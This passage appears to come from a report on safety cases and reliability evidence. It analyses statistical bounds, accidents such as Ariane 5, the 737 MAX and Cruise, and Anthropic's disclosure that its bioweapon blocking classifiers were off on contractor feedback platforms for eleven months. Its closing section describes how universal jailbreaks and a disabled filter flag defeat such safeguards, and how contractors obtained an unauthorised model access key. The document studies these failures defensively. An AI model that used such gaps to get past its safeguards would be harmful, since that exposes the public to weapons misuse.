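Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

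Littlewood and Strigini also examined a possible shortcut, reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. For one experimental program, such a model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They add that any fix may introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired software for a long time.

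Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch sets a limit of one in ten million per year on the risk of catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, a clean record would have to cover 30 million years to show that this limit is met. A few years without catastrophe therefore add almost nothing to such a case, which has to rely on other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do.

### Combining the record with earlier beliefs

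An assessor can include that other evidence by using Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it as the record grows. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements about the failure rate, then takes the most pessimistic result from all the priors consistent with them.

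Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to autonomous vehicles. Their assessor states a confidence θ that the rate of fatal accidents per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor also states a floor that no vehicle could beat, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the rate is below some less demanding value *p*. After *n* miles without a fatality, the worst case is that the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise only just too high to satisfy the claim. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

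θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the 3/n rule, an autonomous vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a fatality before an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. Zhao and colleagues set an engineering goal of making the vehicle a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to make the same claim, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

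The stronger prior reduces the driving required by about 200 million miles compared with the 3/n rule, so it needs good support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this support could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. But *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) argues from the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima that confidence before operation can be badly misplaced. Strigini (2025) illustrates how much a small doubt matters. If nine in ten newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of one in ten million per flight, but the tenth has a risk of one in a hundred, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it due to the one-in-ten chance that the model is the dangerous one.

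Zhao and colleagues also consider a vehicle that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the vehicle, all the miles carry over and it needs no more. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the vehicle needs about 19 million miles without a fatality in the second city. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million that were enough in the first city. This is because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that the vehicle met its goal in the first city, but has only a comparison between the cities to go on in the second.

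Beyond a certain point, each additional clean mile in the first city increases the number of clean miles needed in the second, because it becomes more plausible that the first city is just easy to drive in. Similarly, the dosing company's 9,900 clean answers on other questions may show only that those questions are easy.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the method is conservative only relative to a particular claim, set of beliefs, body of evidence and statistical model. If the model assumes a fixed operational profile and the profile changes, the guarantee no longer holds.

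### How far ahead a clean record reaches

A company deciding whether to expand a service may only need to know how likely the service is to get through the next year without an accident, which is easier to establish than its failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much future operation an accident-free record can support, which they call the confidence horizon. In their simplest version, the prior belief is a probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. If that probability is 90%, an accident-free record supports roughly 95% confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be accident-free. For a test fleet of fixed size, two months without an accident would support that level of confidence in the next ten months.

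The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a clean year covers only about another year and a half. In one example, doubling production immediately cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8. A chatbot can gain users much faster than a factory can build cars, and the new users may ask different questions. Bishop and colleagues assume the vehicles keep operating in the same way, so their method would not have protected the dosing company from the change in its mix of questions.

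The method also depends heavily on the prior when the horizon is long. To reach 95% confidence in as much future operation as the system has already completed, the assessor needs a prior confidence of 82%. To reach 95% confidence in a hundred times as much, the assessor needs a prior confidence of 95%, so the record adds almost nothing.

### What the log leaves out

Even a long record may lack the details an assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a system failed but not how. Its example is an autonomous vehicle's monitor, which repeatedly decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

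Four theorems each cover one combination of two kinds of log and two kinds of prior belief. The detailed log records the type of each failure, and the coarse log doesn't. With the weaker prior, the assessor believes only that the overall failure rate can't be below some tiny value. With the stronger prior, the assessor believes this about each type of failure separately. In the worked scenario, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one wrong decision in nine billion, and wants 95% confidence in a chosen bound.

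As long as the monitor never fails, all four theorems require the same number of correct decisions, because there are no failures to classify. After a single failure, the required numbers differ. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails. With the detailed log and the stronger prior, the assessor needs roughly ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. With the coarse log, about a thousandth of that appears to be enough.

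With the detailed log and the weaker prior, no number of further successes is enough. Under that prior, a good monitor might never make that type of mistake, so one such mistake can count decisively against the monitor. Leaving out the type of failure therefore made the monitor look better than the full evidence justified, even though the assessor's method was designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and accepting the worst result.

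Their reliability targets are illustrative, and they assume that someone has correctly labelled every decision right or wrong. They also restrict the results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. But the problem also affects systems other than cars. If the dosing company's log recorded harmful answers but not whether the patient was a child, nobody could calculate separate bounds for children and adults.

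Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption of independence. When the assessor has some doubt about independence, a growing clean record at first raises confidence in the monitor but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long clean run may mean only that the vehicle has been through a long stretch of easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds the same effect, except when the assessor has grounds to think that the system may have no faults at all.

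### Failed conditions show up sooner than safety does

Checking the mix of questions takes far less data than checking the rate of harm. Suppose an engineer reads 20 log entries chosen at random and finds that four concern children. If the true share were 1%, as the company assumed, fewer than one such sample in 20,000 would contain four or more. Those 20 entries are enough to reject the assumption, whereas supporting a harm rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean answers.

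A smaller change in the share of children's questions, such as from 1% to 2%, would take hundreds of entries to detect, but it would also matter less. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the original test supports the 0.1% limit until that share passes about 3.3%. The company could have calculated this figure before release and used it as the threshold for a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity tied to one claim in the safety case.

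The manager's evidence, that nobody has complained, is much weaker than an audit. Suppose one harmful answer in a hundred leads to a complaint. Then 10,000 answers without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 100 audited answers, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 3%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the chatbot would have to give 300,000 answers without a complaint, with no change to the model or the mix of questions.

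## Accident investigations: Ariane 5, the Boeing 737 MAX and driverless taxis

The dosing chatbot is imaginary, so it was easy to decide which statement in its safety case had failed. After a real accident, investigators often have to reconstruct the argument as well as the failure, because engineers may have given their reasons in a hazard assessment or a design document without anyone gathering them into a safety case. This was true of both the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX.

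### Ariane 5 and a number that grew too large

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, which had no crew, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced the loss to software reused almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in two inertial reference systems, one active and one backup, which measured the rocket's movement and orientation. Part of the software aligned each unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. In doing so it calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded that range, and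 the conversion produced an error.

Engineers knew this kind of error could happen. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and reasoned that each variable was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

The reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds of flight kept the value well within the limit. Ariane 5 initially accelerated harder and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

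The alignment software had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, and they had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence that didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

Even then, one failed conversion didn't have to destroy the rocket. The specification required the active unit to shut down after any error and let the backup take over. But the backup ran the same software on the same movements and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the main computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults,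 which are unlikely to strike two units at once, rather than a design error that both units share.

By the four questions set out earlier, two applicability conditions had failed: that the rocket would fly like an Ariane 4, and that the two units would fail independently. The test of going back to the old deployment also shows that the first condition had failed, because essentially the same unit was still flying on Ariane 4 when the Board reported and had never failed there in this way.

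The reasoning also had a gap. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. Nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off, so although the engineers were right about Ariane 4, they had not shown it. A strict reviewer could have pointed this out years before Ariane 5 flew.

Later decisions kept engineers from finding the gap. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier had no reason to test for it, although it rigorously tested the unit against environmental conditions beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because the units were already qualified. The Board accepted their reasons as technically valid but saw a definite risk in assuming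 that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for Ariane 5.

The Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, testing with real trajectory data and making sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error. It also asked the project to find every implicit assumption in the code and its "justification documents", and to check each one against the equipment's restrictions on use. The justification documents were the nearest thing Ariane 5 had to a safety case. The unit's specification had listed no restrictions on use. If it had, an engineer could have compared them with the new trajectory on paper.

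### The 737 MAX and the pilots' reaction time

The condition that failed on Ariane 5 was about physics. On the Boeing 737 MAX, it was about people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor.

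Boeing's engineers prepared the safety assessments that American certification rules require, rather than a document called a safety case. They rated each possible failure by how bad its effects could be. They rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and calls for less analysis. The rating assumed that pilots would notice the nose moving and start responding within about four seconds, by pulling back on the control column and correcting the trim. If the trouble persisted, it assumed they would switch off the electric trim, following a drill they already knew for a runaway stabiliser.

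On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

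In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined how Boeing had tested its assumptions about pilots. Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser the way MCAS would. It hadn't simulated the failed sensor, so the pilots never faced the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

The assumption about response time was an applicability condition because it concerned the people using the aircraft, and it was false for both crews. But this failure was more blameworthy than a change in the mix of questions put to a chatbot. A test without the alarms can't show how pilots respond with them, so relying on one commits the fallacy of the unrepresentative sample. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an earlier warning to Boeing, a 2012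 simulator session in which one of the company's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS more power at low speed, raising its maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, without changing the hazard rating.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a chance to reconsider between the crashes. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a runaway stabiliser after a false sensor reading. In December its staff estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the worldwide fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

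The first crash cast doubt on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly, while the FAA's estimate was direct evidence that the aircraft was not safe enough without a fix, whatever earlier assessments had concluded. The FAA accepted that a fix was necessary but relied on instructions to pilots in the meantime, so its interim argument depended on much the same assumption that had just failed. In the second crash, the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim as instructed, but then couldn't move the stabiliser by hand and apparently switched the electric trim back on.

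The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. In the new software, MCAS compares two sensors and doesn't act if they disagree. It activates only once for each real event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Airlines must also train pilots in a simulator. The training makes the old assumption about pilots more likely to be true, and the software changes make the aircraft's safety depend much less on that assumption.

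### A driverless taxi with a person underneath

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. When Cruise (2022) asked California for permission to expand, it argued that it had first proved its vehicles in simple surroundings, then increased the scale and difficulty step by step. The vehicles had driven nearly five million miles, more than 600,000 of them without a driver.

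The narrower piece of reasoning that mattered on the night of 2 October 2023 was about what a car should do after a collision. A car standing in traffic endangers others, so Cruise programmed its vehicles to pull over in many cases. The software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what the car had hit, how hard and on which side. Cruise published no safety case for this policy, but a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent shows the reasoning. Cruise (2024) released the analysis, with many passages blacked out, together with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

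Exponent used the car's own data to time the crash. The table counts seconds from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph and carries her forward |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
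| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

The taxi moved off again because of two errors. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, the laser sensors that the collision software relied on, and only her raised leg was in view. The software classified the impact as a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but for a side collision it was set to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane and should have stayed where it was, but the map had the edge of the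 lane wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. One of the side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, therefore looks for "functional insufficiencies", cases where nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, studied more than 2,500 occasions in 2021 when test vehicles in California dropped out of automated mode. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many of these as system faults did.

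Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if its software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to accept given Exponent's own figures. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and Exponent put the braking time from the taxi's speed at 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, so prompt braking would have left time to spare. Exponent's estimate that a typical human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because such a driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Exponent also acknowledged that an attentive human would have found out what had happened before driving on.

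Koopman, who led the writing of the autonomous-vehicle safety standard UL 4600, is most critical of the second movement. Such a manoeuvre is meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". He points out that the industry definition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the state with the lowest possible risk. He thinks a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi, which had stopped for only a twentieth of a second, was already pulling over.

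The crash doesn't fit into just one of the four categories:

- If Cruise's argument included the claim that its software could reliably tell where a collision had occurred, that premise about the system was false.
- Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. This is an applicability condition about the surroundings, and it failed.
- There seems to be a gap in the reasoning as well. Even if a car has correctly detected that it hit a person with its side, it doesn't follow that the person is now clear of the wheels.

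Whether the crash also refuted Cruise's broader claim that its taxis were safe enough depends on what that claim was. One severe injury in five million miles is too little data to establish a rate of severe injury.

Cruise could have made the failed condition true by changing how it operated. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) mentions two ways: waiting for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to move, or keeping a safety driver in the car. Cruise instead changed the software so that the premise would hold. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems and describes an update to the collision software that would have kept the car still on 2 October. That result shows little about the update's safety in other situations, because this was the one situation that everyone at the company already knew about.

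In the same report, Cruise estimated that this defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the five million miles driven earlier without such a collision could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one in 1.7 million miles. At one collision per 10 million miles, a fleet has a 61% chance of driving five million miles without one, and at one per 100 million the chance is 95%. The useful record was even shorter, because a safety driver had been present for most of those miles and would probably have stopped the car.

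People learned of the dragging long before Cruise acted on it. One remote assistant saw the woman on the bonnet and could hear the bumps. A contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos of the scene, some showing a trail of blood behind the car. The company's incident team first classed the crash as minor. The full video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but nobody received a notification until 6:28, after an engineer had worked out what had happened from other data. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day, but in most of those meetings nobody mentioned it. Cruise also left it out of its written one-day and ten-day reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to Quinn Emanuel, employees tried to play the full video in the meetings, expecting officials to see the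 dragging for themselves, but poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it properly.

Koopman reports that the chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the event an extremely rare "edge case" and pointing to the overall driving record. The dosing manager had made the same mistake, but the outcome here was worse. A good overall record was no evidence that a Cruise car would behave safely after hitting somebody. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

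### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has had trouble following this rule since at least 2025. Waymo does have at least a method for making a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, sets out how the company argues that a vehicle is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver. Waymo (2023) describes the assessment as continuing after release, for instance when the company enters a new city.

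NHTSA first investigated in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo changed its software, told the regulator that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November, and filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Because of the defect, a car that had correctly slowed down or stopped for a bus could then drive past while the bus's lights were still flashing.

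The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents had happened after the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In early December 2026 the inquiry was still open, and NHTSA had made no finding against the company.

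The update may have reduced the number of violations per encounter with a bus, even though most of the incidents came after it. The period after the update is much longer than the period before it, and schools had begun to watch for Waymo cars. Calculating the rate would require the number of encounters, and NHTSA has withheld even the total number of incidents. The later incidents do show that the update didn't end the problem.

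Waymo's reassurance that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 has a similar weakness. Schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and pursues it, as with complaints about the dosing chatbot.

Meanwhile, Waymo's overall crash record looked very good. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, reports 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The school-bus violations don't contradict these figures, because those in Waymo's recall filing added nothing to the crash count. The filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's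 *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The crash figures are also no excuse for the violations. Stopped school buses make up a tiny share of driving, so a car could handle every one of them badly and barely change its average crash rate. A safety case for driverless taxis needs a separate claim about school buses, with its own evidence.

That claim is about the system, so the original failure looks like a false premise. The later incidents are harder to classify. If the updated software still makes the same mistake in the same situations, the claim that the update fixed the defect is false. But if Waymo tested the update on the situations it knew about, and the later incidents involved bus stops laid out differently, the tests could be sound for the situations they covered. The failure would then be in applying their results to streets they didn't represent. NHTSA's inquiry into the causes may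 settle this.

### Nimrod, where the reasoning was bad

A failed condition does little to excuse an argument that was unsound from the start. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of surveillance aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a hot air duct.

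Unlike the engineers of Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX, those responsible for the Nimrod had written a document called a safety case, which they finished the year before the accident. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) condemned it in *The Nimrod Review*. The contractor, BAE Systems, had presented the work as complete while about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% were "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had treated the exercise as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after three decades of flying.

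The Nimrod argument would have failed even if the RAF had never changed how it used the aircraft. The dangerous combination of fuel pipes and hot ducts had been there for years, and a competent reviewer could have seen from the document alone that the hazard analysis was unfinished. Under the four questions, the argument's main flaw was a fallacy, though it also contained some false statements about the aircraft. To fix the problem on Ariane 5, engineers could switch off one function and test the rest against the right trajectory, but on the Nimrod somebody had to redo the hazard analysis.

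Haddon-Cave's criticism of "safe anyway" also applies to the other cases. Ariane's engineers trusted a unit because it had worked on Ariane 4, and Cruise's chief executive pointed to the overall driving record. Both records were real but covered too few of the situations that mattered.

### What investigators don't see

These cases show that a reasonable-looking argument can fail because a condition was false, but they can't show how often this happens. Investigators choose cases after something has gone wrong, so accident reports include the failed conditions that led to harm but leave out the conditions that held and most of those that failed harmlessly. Working out what share of failed conditions end in an accident would require a list of all failed conditions, which nobody keeps.

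The night before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit suggested switching off the electric trim, and the crew did so and landed safely. According to Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), they didn't record in the maintenance log that the control column had been shaking or that they had used the runaway-stabiliser drill. MCAS had already activated wrongly in service, and the pilots had needed help to deal with it. If the next flight had landed safely, few people outside the airline would have heard of the incident.

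The Waymo violations are an exception because they came to light without a reported collision. Onlookers can see and film a car passing a stopped school bus, and the rule against it is clear, but they can't see a software variable approaching its limit or a pilot reacting two seconds late.

When a failure is investigated, hindsight makes the engineers look more careless than they may have been. The Ariane 5 Board noted that reviewers on a project of that size successfully handle thousands of potential failures, and that errors like this one are hard to find among them. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. He is right that a driverless car will meet strange situations, but an engineer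 before the crash would have had a very long list of them to consider, and this one would not have stood out as it does now.

It therefore helps to look for evidence from before the accident. By that standard, Boeing did worse than Ariane's engineers, because one of its own pilots had shown years earlier that the assumed reaction time could be wrong. Cruise falls between the two. Its vehicles had often interfered with emergency crews, which Koopman considers ample warning that the company had removed its safety drivers too early. But those incidents didn't indicate that a person could be trapped under a car.

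Investigators also work within limits set by others. The Ariane 5 Board restricted its recommendations to the areas it had examined and didn't review the whole launcher. Cruise paid for both investigations of its crash, one by Quinn Emanuel and one by Exponent. Quinn Emanuel didn't review the safety of the vehicles or interview regulators, and Exponent excluded the company's wider safety systems and culture. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Someone who read only these reports would learn in detail why the car moved, but little about why its designers had thought that was safe.

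## A developer's own report: safeguards that did not cover all the traffic

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its reasons for thinking that its models added very little to the risk of biological and chemical attacks. In August it disclosed that the main safeguard that argument relied on had not run on part of its traffic for eleven months. Anthropic has found no sign that anyone was harmed, so the case shows how a failed condition affects a safety argument without a known accident.

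### The February argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is the first in a series that the company expects to publish every three to six months. Anthropic doesn't call it a safety case, but the report sets out a claim, an argument and evidence for each of four catastrophic risks. One is that individuals or small groups with limited resources might use a model to obtain a known biological or chemical weapon.

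For its weaker models, Anthropic relied on an inability argument: they would add little even for someone with unrestricted access. It couldn't say the same of its stronger ones. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25%, and those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors, and Anthropic was unsure how much a model would help in a real project lasting months. It therefore argued from safeguards instead, roughly as follows:

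1. Blocking classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs and outputs as they pass, stop Claude from giving out the information an attacker would need.
2. Some customers have legitimate work that the classifiers would block. Anthropic vets these customers by hand before exempting them. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a government version of Claude ran without classifiers on classified networks, and a few hundred other people had exemptions.
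3. Anyone else would need a jailbreak. A non-expert would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that soon stops working, or that makes the answers worse, is not much use. The dangerous kind is a "universal" one that works across the whole subject and leaves the answers as good as before.
4. Such jailbreaks seem to be rare. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than 100 people a month had been trying since May 2025. It also hires firms to search for jailbreaks in public and on black markets. It knew of no public universal jailbreak from that period, and it had fixed all but the latest of the jailbreaks it learned of privately, though more slowly than it had hoped.
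5. The other routes, such as stealing the model or misusing somebody's exemption, are unlikely to succeed.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also judged that it had made "a sufficiently strong case" that its products would not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### The conditions behind it

Anthropic acknowledged that the argument rested on several assumptions and described how it monitored them. The argument also depends on conditions that Anthropic did not state outright but that follow from how the argument works.

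| Condition | Stated or implied | How Anthropic checked it |
|---|---|---|
| A non-expert needs help over weeks or months | Stated, with some doubt | Consulting experts |
| Universal jailbreaks are rare | Stated | Payments to outside testers, searches by hired firms |
| People with exemptions can be trusted | Stated | Vetting, watching for leaked access keys |
| The classifiers block the same content on every platform | Stated | Regular identical test prompts on three platforms |
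| Everyone without an exemption goes through the classifiers | Implied | A periodic inventory of deployed models |
| Somebody would notice if the classifiers stopped running | Implied | The same test prompts |

Anthropic had considered the last condition to some extent in a footnote about the classifiers on Claude's outputs going down while the model kept answering harmful questions. The company would treat such a period as similar to one when a universal jailbreak was available, "although worse", and it expected these outages to be rare. An earlier analysis estimated that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in five to ten.

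### Eleven months without classifiers

Developers pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. At Anthropic, outside vendors supplied many of these people, who worked through what the company calls human feedback platforms. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the classifiers had not run on any traffic from these platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. The gap had existed for nine months when Anthropic published the February argument.

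The fullest press account, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), puts the traffic at about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. Two commentaries on the 186-page report give the same totals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web, the great majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors had vetted them, but many vendors could not have screened out even the limited kind of attacker that the February argument was about. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

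These 50,000 people were in effect exempt from the classifiers, although nobody had decided to exempt them. They outnumbered the exemptions Anthropic had counted in February, outside its government service, by almost five to one, though the comparison is rough because the 50,000 accumulated over eleven months and the February figure was for a single date. By the footnote's standard, the gap also lasted far longer than Anthropic had allowed for. One day in five to ten would be 33 to 67 days over the same eleven months, whereas the classifiers were off on these platforms every day. But the gap was open only to people a vendor had hired, while a public jailbreak is open to anyone who looks for it.

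The cause was a single flag, intended only for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging. Reviewers therefore received no record of content that a classifier would have blocked.

Anthropic then went back to the raw transcripts. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the human side had written during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The results, as The Next Web reports them, break down like this:

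| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | |
| From deliberate red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

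The gap ended in April 2026. Press accounts don't describe the repair. That month, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of another failure on the same platforms, where a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, also without biological classifiers. The timing suggests that one investigation may have led to the other.

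Anthropic also corrected the February verdict. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" instead of "very low", and says that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". (The August report made the same change to its rating for misalignment, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported, but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

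### What failed and what survived

Nothing in the disclosure suggests that the classifiers work less well than Anthropic had thought. Outside testers attacked models that had the classifiers switched on, and their results are still good evidence of how hard those classifiers are to get past. But the results don't apply to the feedback platforms, where no classifier was running. Conversations there had, at most, the model's trained refusals as protection. Anthropic had written in February that publicly known jailbreaks could get round the refusals of most current models, which was why it needed classifiers.

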